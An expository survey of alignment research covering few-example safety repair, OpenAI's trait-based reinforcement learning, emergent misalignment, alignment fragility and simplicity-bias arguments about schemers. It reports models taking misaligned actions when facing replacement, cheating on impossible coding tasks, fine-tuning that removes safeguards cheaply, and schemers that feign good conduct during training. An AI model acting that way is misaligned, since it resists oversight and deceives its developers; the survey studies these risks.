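Li and colleagues also tested their method on models that work as agents and learn that they may be replaced. Their spec explained why fear of termination can distort a model's judgement. Training on documents and then fine-tuning cut misaligned actions from 68 to 5 percent in Qwen2.5 32B and from 54 to 7 percent in Qwen3 32B. Fine-tuning alone, on responses that included reasoning, cut them only to 48 and 14 percent. Models trained on the documents needed 10 to 60 times less fine-tuning data to match a given result. That comparison excludes the 41 million tokens of documents, and much of the teaching had moved to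 that earlier stage.

They also compared specs that explained the values behind five rules with specs of the same length that added more detailed rules. Both led to better conduct than the bare rules, but explanations did more to stop models from twisting a rule to justify harm. In Qwen2.5, the rate of this behavior fell from 20 percent to 2 percent with explanations and to 12 percent with detailed rules. These results give some support to the view that reasons help. The benefit of documents may not survive every kind of later training. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* found that most of the effect of a different set of documents disappeared after training in reasoning.

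### Repairing a model with one example

Studies that repair damaged models use the fewest examples. Fine-tuning a chat model on harmful examples, or even on harmless tasks, can make it stop refusing dangerous requests. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) repaired such models by fine-tuning each one for ten passes on a single example, in which a user asks how to bypass system security checks and the model declines.

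| Model | Harmful requests fulfilled at first | After 100 harmful examples | After the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |

The repair worked equally well after 1,000 harmful examples. GPT-4.1 also recovered, with ten examples, the minimum that OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepts.

To explain this, Zhang and colleagues examined the gradient, which lists how a small change in each parameter would affect the model's error on the example. They split the gradient for each table of weights into separate patterns of change and ordered these by size, s1, s2 and so on. The share of the gradient in the k largest patterns is

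share = (s1² + … + sk²) / (s1² + s2² + …)

In Llama 3.1 8B, the 20 largest patterns, out of thousands, made up 92 percent of the gradient. This is partly expected, because a short text can't produce more patterns than it has tokens. A comparison of the single example with the average of 256 other refusals gives better evidence. Their main patterns overlapped by 0.83 to 0.94 in three of the models, where 1 means that they coincide. Changing the damaged models along only 20 patterns also restored their safety. Different refusals evidently change a model's parameters in much the same way, so a single refusal can be used in place of many.

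The repaired models had all learned to refuse harmful requests before the researchers damaged them, and the table suggests that the single example, an exchange about security checks, restored that behavior. Each model returned to roughly its level before the damage, or slightly below, and Mistral remained the least safe. If the example had taught refusal from scratch, the three models should have ended up at similar levels.

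The example also doesn't involve poisons, fraud or threats, so the model's other refusals must rely on a concept of harm it already had. The studies of steering found that a very small change can switch on refusal. Scores on ordinary tasks hardly changed, so the repaired models weren't refusing everything, though these tasks include few harmless requests that sound dangerous.

Zhang and colleagues also cite earlier research in which ten harmful examples, costing less than 20 cents, removed a GPT model's safeguards. If teaching safety with one example showed that safety is simple, this result would show much the same about helping criminals.

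Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGrad*, used a small number of examples to prevent the damage in the first place. Their method computes two gradients at each step of fine-tuning, one for the user's task (u) and one for safety (s). If the two conflict, which means that u · s is negative, it removes the conflicting part:

u' = u − (u · s / s · s) s

For example, if u is (3, −1) and s is (0, 1), then u' is (3, 0), which keeps the part of the task that doesn't affect safety. In the standard test, a tenth of the user's data was harmful. The model gave unsafe answers to 51 percent of harmful prompts without protection, and to 3.5 percent with this method and 20 safety examples.

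But these 20 examples contain far more information than 20 refusals. Yi and colleagues in effect used the original, undamaged model as a teacher. At each position in an example, they trained the damaged model to match all the probabilities that the original gave to possible next tokens. With ten examples, training on the refusals alone left the rate at 31.5 percent, compared with 4.6 percent for training on the full probabilities. Using refusals alone, the model needed at least 100 examples to become comparably safe.

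The choice of examples also carries information. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) added safety data equal to 1 percent of the task data while fine-tuning Llama 3 8B on seven harmless tasks. Attacks succeeded 59 percent of the time on average when the safety examples were chosen at random, and 14 percent of the time when they were chosen to fill gaps in what the model already refused. Both sets had the same number of examples, so that number alone is a poor measure of how much a model has to be taught.

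### A thousand examples of mathematics

*LIMA* (2023) popularized the idea that fine-tuning mostly brings out what a model already knows. It fine-tuned a language model on 1,000 prompts and responses written in the style of a helpful assistant. It also proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which says that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which format to use with people. "Alignment" here mostly meant style, so the result isn't direct evidence about values. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) adds that success with a few examples shows that superficial methods work to some degree, but not how much of alignment is superficial.

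Two years later, a similar number of examples worked for mathematics, a skill most people consider hard. *LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5 32B on 817 mathematics problems with detailed solutions. The model's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students, rose from 16.5 to 57.1 percent. Training on 100,000 examples from a standard collection instead lowered the score to 6.5 percent.

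Ye and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen1.5, an older model with the same size and design, on the same 817 problems, and it scored only 10.0 percent. The main difference was that Qwen2.5 was pretrained on better data, especially for mathematics and code. The small number of examples was enough for Qwen2.5 only because it had learned the rest of what it needed in pretraining.

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, got a similar result by training Qwen2.5 32B on 1,000 problems, mostly mathematical, with reasoning written by a Google model. Qwen went from solving 8 of the exam's 30 problems to solving 15, and to 17 when the researchers made it think for longer. Training on all 59,000 problems in their collection added little. By their own grading, only 54 percent of the 1,000 solutions were correct, so the examples can't have worked mainly by supplying right answers. They must have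 shown the model how to reason at length with mathematics it already knew.

Training Qwen on reasoning improved its mathematics a great deal, even though many of the answers were wrong. Consistent with this, training Claude on correct actions without reasons did little to improve its conduct. By the bound that links bits to examples, a thousand labelled cases can determine about 65 bits at a 5 percent error rate. Whole written solutions carry much more information than labels, but still far less than a network would need to learn mathematics or morality from scratch.

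These studies therefore remove one argument for thinking that values are easier to learn than skills. They also count against the older view that values are harder, at least for values that people write about as often as they write about mathematics. Ye and colleagues note that the 2023 result needed only a model with general knowledge, whereas theirs was not possible until models had much more mathematical pretraining and could reason at length. This might mean that models can learn good conduct earlier than advanced mathematics, as Belrose and Pope expected. But an assistant's style is much easier to learn than contest mathematics, so the comparison is uneven.

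### What would a fair comparison hold fixed?

A fair test would teach a value and a skill to the same network, straight after pretraining. Claude Sonnet 4 had already had safety training, and the Qwen models used for the mathematics results had already been fine-tuned. The examples for the value and the skill should come from equally good teacher models, since much of the information in a small dataset can come from the model that wrote it. The test cases should also differ from the training cases by the same amount for both. A mathematics problem has a checkable answer, but a moral test has to include situations where the intended value conflicts with other values that also fit the training examples.

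The test should also count bits instead of examples. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) come closest to doing this in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*. They measure conditional complexity with an allowance for errors, since a program that uses the network only has to reach a chosen score. They looked for short programs that contained either a compressed prompt, compressed training examples or a set of extra weights.

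They applied this to networks that had finished the main stage of pretraining. Before adaptation, these networks solved at most 30 percent of a set of grade-school mathematics problems. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised OLMo 3 32B's score to 72 percent. The program is close in size to the 4,000-bit instruction that gave Claude's transcripts their ethical reasoning, though producing those transcripts also required the prompts that generated the scenarios. In OLMo 3 7B, a program of 3,992 bits raised the quality score for English-to-French translation from 22.6 to 34.4.

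The last few points of performance took many more bits. OLMo 3 7B needed about 5 million bits to reach its best score in mathematics and 25 million to reach its best score in following instructions. In another model, SmolLM3, the mathematics score levelled off only at 50 billion bits. So which of two tasks is simpler can depend on the network and on the score required, and the claim that values are simpler than skills has no definite meaning until someone specifies both.

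Vergara-Browne and colleagues did not include a moral task. The closest task was instruction following, but it used instructions that a computer can check, which have little to do with ethics.

Baines and colleagues also taught their models a skill, so their work is another partial comparison. They invented a programming language, "Python 4", with odd rules such as ending every line with two semicolons, and trained models on documents about it. They then fine-tuned the models on examples that demonstrated four of the rules but not four others. In the largest model, use of the demonstrated rules rose from 76 to 91 percent during fine-tuning, while use of the others fell from 75 to 50 percent.

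The trading charter also had clauses that fine-tuning never demonstrated. The same model followed these 53 percent of the time if it had read about the charter, and 19 percent if it had not. For both the value and the skill, the model was unreliable on rules it had read about but not seen in the fine-tuning examples. The figures can't show which was easier to teach, because one pair compares a model before and after fine-tuning and the other compares models with and without the documents. The charter is also a procedure for assigning crews by criteria such as who has had the fewest voyages this year, so it is closer to a programming rule than to a value like honesty.

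Researchers could fill the gap by adding moral choices to the tasks that Vergara-Browne and colleagues used. Starting from a pretrained network such as OLMo 3, they would look for the shortest program that makes it choose as people would when honesty conflicts with approval or profit. They could then plot the network's score against the program's length, next to the curve for mathematics. To put both curves on one scale, they could measure each score as a share of the difference between the unadapted network's score and a careful human's.

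## Does teaching one good trait teach the others, and does it last?

If goodness is a compact feature of a network, training that strengthens one part of it should strengthen the rest. For example, a model that learns to be more truthful about medicine should also cheat less at programming. To check this, OpenAI trained a model on good conduct and measured the effect on more than 50 other tests.

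### OpenAI's experiment

Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, chose fifteen traits, such as truthfulness, fairness, openness to correction and caution about irreversible steps, and twelve domains, such as health, law and creative writing. A language model wrote conversations in which one of the traits was hard to show, along with criteria for a good response. In one, a director wants to brighten the status lights on 620 working robots, which would require new firmware, before a VIP visit in 50 minutes. A good response would be to update only a few robots that are charging, prepare to reverse the change, and admit the remaining risk.

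The team used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries responses and training makes the highly scored ones more likely. They replaced 5 percent of OpenAI's standard training data with the trait conversations. A baseline model started from the same point and trained with the same amount of computing, but only on the standard data. On new conversations about seven of the traits, the trait-trained model scored 0.61 out of 1 and the baseline scored 0.41.

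The more important comparison used 53 independently built tests on subjects such as deception, cheating and health advice. Jagadeesh and colleagues also trained a model whose 5 percent came only from health conversations, and gave it 19 tests unrelated to health.

| Trait data | Tests | Better than baseline | Significantly better | Significantly worse | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All domains | 53 | 44 | 30 | 3 | +9.1 points |
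| Health only | 19 | 17 | 14 | 1 | +11.3 points |

If each of the 53 tests were an independent coin toss, 44 or more improvements would happen less than once in a million tries. The tests overlap, so the real probability is higher. The published margins of error also cover only the sampling of test questions, not the variation between runs of the same training.

One test unrelated to health used programming tasks that were impossible to solve honestly. The baseline scored 0.14 and the health-trained model 0.40, where higher scores mean less cheating. On a test of general misalignment, the gain was only 3.7 points and could have been chance. Transfer also worked in the other direction. A model whose trait data left out health and science still improved on health tests.

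Rewarding the traits improved results on seven of ten representative tests. When the team kept the conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction-following instead, none of the ten improved significantly, so the conversations alone didn't produce these gains.

Refusals explain part of the improvement. The trait-trained model refused 24 percent of the time on a set of alignment tests, compared with 13 percent for the baseline. Jagadeesh and colleagues therefore compared the two models on questions that neither refused, and report an average gain of 11 points over 20 tests. The average gain was 20 points on the seven tests that measure the trained traits, but about 6 points on the other 13. There was no gain on the tests of scheming and of deception in written reasoning.

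Models may also behave better when they can tell someone is testing them. Sixteen of the 53 tests used data from real users. The trait-trained model did better on 14 of these, but by only 3.6 points on average. That implies an average gain of about 11.5 points on the other 37 tests. Some of the gain may depend on prompts that look like tests, or the tests with real data may leave less room for improvement.

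The study is good evidence that good conduct carries over from one subject to another, but weaker evidence that one trait carries over to another, because no version of the experiment trained a single trait. Some of the fifteen traits are also closer to competence than to morality, such as giving short answers with a lot of practical value. The trait-trained model improved by 4.7 points on graduate-level science questions and by 7.1 points on software engineering, so part of what carried over may have been carefulness. Researchers could train a model only on fairness and then test whether it became more truthful.

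### Are models that do well on one test good all round?

If a single trait were responsible, existing models that did well on one alignment test would also tend to do well on the rest. Jagadeesh and colleagues compared 13 OpenAI models on 33 tests and found an average rank correlation of 0.107 between pairs of tests. Randomly shuffled scores nearly always gave averages between −0.019 and 0.029, so the correlation is real but weak. If a single trait produced all of it and affected every test equally, that trait would explain only about 11 percent of the differences between models on each test.

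The team also found that one component, the weighted combination of tests that best summarizes the scores, explains 28.2 percent of the variance. Shuffled scores gave 15 to 21 percent. This seems to favor a single trait, but the formula for the common component of several directions, applied to 33 tests with an average correlation of 0.107, gives only

(1 + 32 × 0.107) / 33 = 13 percent.

The observed share is twice as large, so the tests can't all depend on the component equally. Some groups of tests must correlate much more strongly than others. With only 13 models, chance also inflates the share.

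Other comparisons had different results. In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) tested models from nine companies in 904 scenarios where good behavior had a downside. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analyzed eight safety benchmarks, and *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) compared benchmarks for models that work as agents.

| Study | Models | Measures | Typical correlation | Variance explained by one component |
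|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petrova and Burden | 24 | 37 behaviors | 0.54 | 60% |
| *Safety, or Just Capability?* | 18 | Agent benchmarks | 0.22 | 49% |
| *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* | 134 | 8 safety benchmarks | – | 47% |
| Jagadeesh and colleagues | 13 | 33 alignment tests | 0.11 | 28% |

Petrova and Burden's results look most like what a single trait would produce. For 37 behaviors with an average correlation of 0.54, the formula gives 55 percent, close to the 60 percent they observed. Nearly all the behaviors share the component, except self-preservation, which had a slightly negative relation to it. But models' scores on the component correlated at 0.72 with a measure of general capability. Petrova and Burden add that developers may train for many kinds of good behavior at once, which would make those behaviors correlate even if they had nothing in common inside the network. Such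 training differs more among models from nine companies than among models from one, which may explain some of the gap between their figure and OpenAI's.

The other two studies favor several traits over a single one. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, three factors fit the scores better than one, and the factor that included truthfulness was almost unrelated to strictness about refusing (0.01). *Safety, or Just Capability?* does not infer a common safety factor, partly because the main component in its analysis placed one safety benchmark opposite two others.

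OpenAI's training experiment is better evidence than any of these correlations, because its two models had the same developer and differed in only 5 percent of their training.

### The spread of bad conduct

Bad conduct can also spread from one topic to others, as it did in the models that OpenAI repaired with assistant features. Researchers reported this effect in 2025 and called it emergent misalignment. The spread largely disappeared when the training data gave the same outputs a legitimate purpose, so the models had apparently learned something about the intention behind the outputs. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) attributes the spread from four unrelated domains to a small set of directions that the model had before fine-tuning.

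Yudkowsky thought emergent misalignment was possibly the best AI news of 2025 so far. In a passage quoted in thezvi's blog post *On Emergent Misalignment*, he explained that good things, including skills such as writing secure code, seemed to be getting tangled up with each other in a "central preference vector". If a model has one general way of telling good from bad, then training that reverses part of it will reverse the rest. Developers could also use this connection to influence many hidden parts of a model by training its visible behavior.

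Yudkowsky called all of this extremely speculative and didn't expect it to hold for a superintelligence, which he thought would keep its preferences separate from its knowledge. He thought the entanglement might only let people do more with AI systems before those systems turned on them. He also pointed out that models retrained to be malicious can still speak English, so their central abilities can't be very closely tied to their values. And he saw a risk that a system that broke one rule might then become bad in general.

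Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, considered the finding bad news. He already believed that good behavior generalizes well, so what was new to him was that training can have broad unintended effects. Another commenter, Janus, worried that developers might be unable to change one aspect of a model without changing its whole alignment.

The evidence does not fit neatly with the single axis from good to bad that the word "vector" suggests. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) measured eight kinds of misconduct separately after narrow training. Models with the same overall rate of misconduct often differed widely in which kinds they showed, whereas a single axis would predict similar profiles. Some models were also far more susceptible than others, and one hardly changed. These results fit better with the geometry of moral directions, which overlap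 but remain distinct.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could learn narrow misconduct without behaving worse elsewhere. They trained one model on one dataset with various learning schedules, which change the size of the training steps over time. No schedule clearly improved the model's conduct elsewhere while fitting the narrow data equally well.

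Yudkowsky's tangle predicts this, but a learning schedule changes only the route training takes and adds no pressure to keep the lesson narrow. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier research that found the broad solution much easier to reach than the narrow one, which implies that a narrow solution exists. The damage was also uneven. A model's activations for a question before the narrow training predicted 20 to 50 percent of the variation in its scores afterwards.

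*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the spread of bad conduct but found it brittle. The team alternated between training a model on bad advice and on good advice. At first, 40 good examples seemed to repair the model, and further training on bad advice no longer misaligned it. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and when the team made the lengths similar, bad advice misaligned the repaired model again. The difference in length therefore explains why the repair had looked quick and permanent, but not why the model became misaligned in the first place. A sudden internal change that earlier research had linked to the onset of misalignment also didn't reliably coincide with the change in behavior.

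### Why good conduct might wear off

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) explains the fragility of alignment in terms of data compression. A model that predicts text well can store it in few bits, just as a good probe shortens the code for a set of labels, so training a model to predict text is the same as training it to compress text. A model of limited size can't compress all its data perfectly, and training gives more weight to larger datasets.

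Suppose a model is pretrained on a million examples, aligned with a thousand, and then trained on a hundred of a different kind. The hundred equal a tenth of the alignment data but only 0.01 percent of the pretraining data. The model will therefore lose far more of what it learned from the alignment data than of what it learned in pretraining.

Ji and colleagues prove a version of this under simplifying assumptions. Let D1 be the pretraining data and D2 the much smaller alignment data, and let k be the size of D1 divided by the size of D2. As a small third dataset grows, the model's compression of both gets worse, but the rate for D2 is on the order of k times the rate for D1. They compare the datasets to springs joined end to end. The same force stretches every spring, but a stiff one stretches less:

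F ∝ |Di| × ΔKL(model, Di)

|Di| is the size of dataset i and corresponds to stiffness. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from those of the dataset, and ΔKL is its change. F is the same for every dataset. In the example, k is 1,000, so the model moves about a thousand times as far from the alignment data as from the pretraining data.

To test the idea, Ji and colleagues saved three copies of a model at successive stages of fine-tuning. They trained earlier copies to imitate later ones and vice versa. Returning to an earlier stage was easier, meaning the training error was lower, in all 27 comparisons across three models and three datasets. Some of the differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721.

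In another experiment, they trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews and then on up to 2,000 negative ones. Models that had seen more positive reviews wrote more positively at first, but their positivity fell faster during the negative training and ended up lower. They found the same pattern with safe and unsafe replies. The initial fall was steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

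The theory explains why a little fine-tuning can undo a lot of alignment, but it has gaps. The theorem describes a model trained on all the datasets together, whereas developers train on them one after another. It also assumes the datasets are unrelated, although pretraining text contains many examples of good conduct. The formula alone seems to predict that adding positive reviews would make a model harder to shift, because they make the spring stiffer, but in the experiment they made it easier to shift. Ji and colleagues attribute this to the model being further from its pretrained state.

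### Why OpenAI's model held up better

The alignment in OpenAI's study was harder to undo. When Jagadeesh and colleagues prompted their models to play a harmful medical adviser, the baseline model's average score on five health and mental health tests fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the trait-trained model's fell only from 0.455 to 0.336. A prompt to play a helpful adviser raised both models' scores by about 0.09, so the trait-trained model had not simply stopped responding to prompts.

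They then fine-tuned models on bad conduct in the health domain and measured how far the scores fell:

| Test | Fall without reinforcement learning | Fall after trait training |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's Model Spec | 0.27 | 0.16 |

The comparison model in this experiment had no reinforcement learning, unlike the baseline in the other experiments. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that the extra resistance could therefore come from reinforcement learning in general rather than from the traits. Repeating the harmful fine-tuning on the baseline from the other experiments would show which explanation is right.

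The health test results don't conflict much with the compression account, since the trait-trained model lost nearly as much as the other one. The account fits the other tests less well, because a small amount of late training may have protected the model well there. One possible explanation is that the reward strengthened a kind of character the model had already learned in pretraining, and the much larger pretraining dataset would then help keep it in place. Ji and colleagues also fine-tuned smaller models on fixed examples, and their results may not carry over to reinforcement learning.

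The table also gives some evidence against a fixed "central preference vector" that controls all good conduct. With such a vector, scores on the health tests and the broader tests should have fallen by similar amounts in both models. In the model without reinforcement learning, they fell by 0.33 on the two health tests and 0.36 on the three broader tests, on average. In the trait-trained model, they fell by 0.26 on the health tests but only 0.10 on the broader ones. That model learned much of the bad conduct in health without extending most of it to other subjects, so training can apparently loosen the connection between one kind of good conduct and another.

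## Does a bias towards simple functions favour good values or bad ones?

When several goals fit the training data equally well, something other than that data determines which one a network learns. In the cheese experiments, it was the documents the model had been trained on beforehand. A more general influence may be a simplicity prior, a tendency that exists before training to favour functions with short descriptions. Some people expect this prior to favour good values, because networks usually learn the pattern people intended rather than one of the many others that fit the data. Others expect it to favour bad ones, because the simplest goal that does well in training may have nothing to do with human values.

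### Do networks favor simple functions?

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, studied a small network with seven inputs and one output, each either 0 or 1. The function it computes is a list of 128 answers, one for each possible input, so there are 2^128 possible functions (about 3 × 10^38). They set the network's parameters at random, up to ten billion times, and counted how often each function came up. Some came up many times, whereas if all functions were equally likely, almost certainly none would have come up twice. The frequencies fit a curve on which the most common function has a probability of about 1 percent and the rarest is about 39 orders of magnitude less likely. Most of that range is extrapolation, since ten billion samples can cover only about ten orders of magnitude.

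The common functions were all simple by a measure called Lempel-Ziv complexity, which is low for strings that repeat themselves. Valle Pérez and colleagues had expected this because of a bound from information theory:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

P(f) is the probability that random parameters produce the function f, and K(f) is an estimate of its Kolmogorov complexity. The constants a and b depend on the network's design but not on the function. If a is 1, each extra bit of complexity halves the highest probability a function can have.

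The bound holds because a likely function always has a short description. Anyone who knows the network's design can list its functions from most to least likely. A function with a probability of one in a thousand must be among the first thousand, so its position on the list identifies it in about 10 bits. A function that needs a long description therefore can't be likely.

Carlsmith suspects that this result is nearly trivial, since the same reasoning seems to work for any way of choosing parameters at random. It does have some content, because it holds only if the network's design is much simpler than the functions it produces. Carlsmith finds the experiments more convincing, because Lempel-Ziv complexity doesn't depend on the network. The bound is also only an upper limit. *Exploring simplicity bias in 1D dynamical systems* (2024) points out that many outputs are far less likely than 2^(−K),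 so a function can be very simple and still almost never occur.

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, tested whether the bias causes good generalization. They varied its strength by changing how widely the random starting parameters were spread, then trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the rest. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit any 64 answers, and a learner that picks one at random does no better than guessing on the other inputs. When the target function was simple, the strongly biased network made far fewer errors than the weakly biased one. When the target was very complex, both did badly. Weakening the bias also made larger networks worse at recognizing images.

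A small difference in the bias matters because complex functions are so numerous. The number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity. If the probability of each function also halves with each bit, every level of complexity gets about the same total probability. If it falls only as 2^(−0.9K), where K is the function's complexity in bits, functions of 100 bits together get about a thousand times as much probability as the simplest ones, and a learner will usually find something too complicated.

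Training adjusts a network's parameters step by step, rather than picking them at random until some fit the data. But Mingard and colleagues found that their trained networks ended up with particular kinds of functions about as often as random picking would have produced them. So at least in small networks, the bias in random parameters largely carries over to trained ones.

### From small networks to language models

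Language models show a similar bias. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) found that GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, tends to generate simple sequences even with random parameters. Training made the sequences simpler still, reducing their average complexity from 98 to 46 in the large version of the model. *Neural Redshift* (2024) traced the bias in untrained networks to their building blocks. One of these is the activation function, a fixed curve that the network applies to numbers between steps. Some activation functions bias the network towards complex sequences instead, so the bias towards simplicity depends on the network's design.

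Simplicity also affects the order in which models learn patterns. Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024), in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, showed that language models first learn how small groups of words interact. Their error on these interactions then stops falling, while they continue to learn how larger groups interact. So an early preference for simple patterns doesn't stop a model from learning complicated ones when they help it predict the data.

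It is less clear which kind of simplicity matters. *ALTA* (2024) compared trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, with two programs for the same task, one with 7 rules and one with 31. The transformers behaved more like the 31-rule program, which needed fewer layers to run. Transformers may therefore be biased towards computations with few steps rather than those with short descriptions.

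Fine-tuning starts from a pretrained network rather than from random parameters, so its outcome depends on which goals are easy to reach from that network, and none of these experiments measured how easy they are to reach. Mingard and colleagues think much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 comes from biases that arise during training, beyond the bias towards simple functions that networks have at the start.

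### Can a schemer have a simpler goal?

The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger has argued that a simplicity bias favors scheming, which means behaving well in training as a means to other goals. Suppose one model wants to make as many paperclips as possible and another wants as much hydrogen as possible. If both understand that developers will retrain a model that misbehaves, both have a reason to behave well for now. Almost any long-term goal would therefore lead to the same high score, so training can settle on the simplest one. A model that scores well because it sincerely shares its developers' goal needs that specific goal, which is probably more complicated.

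Hubinger treats a model's complexity as the sum of the complexities of its world model, its planning procedure and its goal. He assumes the first two are the same for schemers and well-intentioned models, so any difference in complexity comes from the goal.

Carlsmith tried to estimate how large this difference could be. He had assumed that representing honesty takes at most about a million parameters. Even if a schemer's goal took a single parameter and the schemer could leave out honesty entirely, it would save at most 999,999 parameters, or about a millionth of a trillion-parameter network. But a schemer has to represent honesty in order to imitate an honest model, so it saves only the parameters needed for a pointer, the part of the network that picks out an existing concept as the thing to pursue.

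Pointing to a complicated concept may take no more parameters than pointing to a simple one. Carlsmith compares pleasure with *wabi-sabi*, a Japanese ideal of imperfect and impermanent beauty. *Wabi-sabi* may be harder to learn, but it isn't obvious that pursuing it takes more parameters once a network has learned both. If the network stored its concepts in a numbered list with the simplest first, pleasure might be number 15 and *wabi-sabi* number 125,355. Those numbers take 4 and 17 bits to write, a difference of only 13 bits. Carlsmith doubts that networks contain anything much like this list.

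In Carlsmith's thought experiment with 2^50 concepts, a pointer to a concept needs at most 50 bits on average. If each bit takes one parameter, an intended goal with a pointer of average length would need at most about 50 more parameters than the simplest goal a schemer could have. Those 50 parameters are a twenty-billionth of the network. Carlsmith concludes that schemers can probably have simpler goals, but that the advantage may be very small.

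He also distrusts the argument because of what it implies about schemers. If training selected strongly for simple goals, and pursuing hydrogen happened to be the simplest goal, a model trained to collect gold coins could end up pursuing hydrogen, even though hydrogen played no part in its training. That seems unlikely. Perhaps a network more easily adopts goals that are prominent in training, but the intended goal is also prominent and would get the same advantage.

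### Are fifty bits negligible?

Fifty bits are a negligible share of a network's capacity, but they can make an enormous difference to a probability. Under a prior that gives each function a weight of 2^(−K), a model that takes 50 more bits to describe is 2^50 times less likely at the start, a factor of about 10^15. Bayes' rule shows how training data change these odds. If S is a schemer and H is a well-intentioned model,

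P(S given data) / P(H given data) = P(S) / P(H) × P(data given S) / P(data given H)

In the experiment with the trading charter, a few informative examples would erase a lead of 20 bits. But a successful schemer gives the same answers in training as a well-intentioned model, so the last ratio is 1 and no amount of such data reduces the factor of 10^15.

The result holds even if the schemer's goal is no simpler than the intended one. Suppose that every concept has a 50-bit label and that almost any of them could motivate scheming. The schemers' goals together would then outweigh the intended goal by about 10^15 to one.

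However, this calculation leaves out the bits needed for scheming itself. A schemer has to work out that it is in training, what a well-intentioned model would do, and when to stop pretending. Carlsmith notes that this reasoning might take extra parameters. At 16 bits each, four parameters would add 64 bits, which is more than the 50 bits saved on the goal. If the reasoning took 100 bits, the schemer would be 50 bits longer overall, and the odds would be 10^15 to one against it. But a model that can already make long-term plans might not need extra parameters, since it could work out for itself that pretending would help. Which model is simpler therefore depends on a few dozen bits that nobody knows how to measure.

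Whether capacity or probability is the right measure depends on how simplicity affects training. In the mechanism Carlsmith finds most convincing, a simpler algorithm leaves more parameters free for other work, which raises the model's score. If that is the only mechanism, capacity is the right measure, because freeing 50 parameters out of a trillion would hardly change the score. But if training resembles picking at random among the parameter settings that fit the data, probability is the right measure.

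In the experiments on small networks, training found different kinds of functions about as often as random picking would. This favors judging a goal by its probability rather than its share of capacity, so a tiny share is not enough to dismiss Hubinger's argument. But the experiments don't establish the factor of 10^15 for language models. They compared lists of 128 answers, not goals inside a network that already knows about the world. Fine-tuning may also settle on the first goal it reaches that works well, even if a simpler one exists further away. And the factor assumes that the constant a in the bound is 1. If a were 0.1 for goals in a language model, 50 bits would give a factor of only 2^5, or 32.

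The two kinds of model may also differ in how well they fit the data. Suppose a schemer gives the rewarded answer 99.9 percent of the time and a well-intentioned model always does. Each example then favors the well-intentioned model by only 0.0014 bits, but about 35,000 examples are enough to cancel a 50-bit advantage in simplicity for the schemer. If the well-intentioned model is the one that sometimes loses points, the data favors the schemer instead.

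Researchers could test the idea by choosing pairs of goals that fit the same fine-tuning data, measuring how many bits each goal takes to describe given the network, and fine-tuning many copies of the network on that data. If each extra bit roughly halved the number of copies that learned a goal, the probability calculation would apply to fine-tuning as well.

### Do counting arguments prove too much?

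Some people argue, without mentioning simplicity, that training will probably produce a schemer because many more goals lead to scheming than to sincere good conduct. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would show that neural networks can't learn anything.

Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions that fit the 992 training problems has more than 430 million digits. Almost all of these functions give wrong answers to the other problems. The network still succeeded on new problems, although a counting argument would predict that it would fail. Ordinary training avoids such bad solutions even though networks can represent them. Other researchers deliberately trained networks to fit their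 training data perfectly while doing no better than chance on new data, and the parameters of these networks were often close to those of good ones.

In the discussion of the essay, Hubinger replied that the mistake is counting functions instead of the programs or parameter settings that produce them. A simple function leaves many bits free, so many different programs compute it. Suppose every program is 20 bits long, a simple rule uses only the first 5 bits, and a memorized table of answers uses 18. Suppose also that one in 1,024 of the possible tables fits the training data.

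| | Simple rule | Memorized tables |
|---|---|---|
| Functions that fit the data | 1 | 256 |
| Programs for each function | 32,768 | 4 |
| Programs that fit the data | 32,768 | 1,024 |

Counting functions favors memorization by 256 to 1, while counting programs favors the simple rule by 32 to 1. So a counting argument can predict that networks generalize, as long as it counts programs rather than functions. This explains why one commenter called counting and simplicity two sides of the same coin.

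With this correction, counting arguments can still work in principle, but they are much harder to carry out, because someone would have to estimate how many parameter settings produce schemers and how many produce well-intentioned models. Hubinger and one of his critics agreed that nobody understands the parameters of large networks well enough to do that.

Overfitting is also easier to detect than scheming, because a network that has memorized its training data fails on new problems, while a schemer would pass the same tests as a well-intentioned model. The success of neural networks on new problems therefore shows that they learn the intended behavior, but it is much weaker evidence about why they behave that way.

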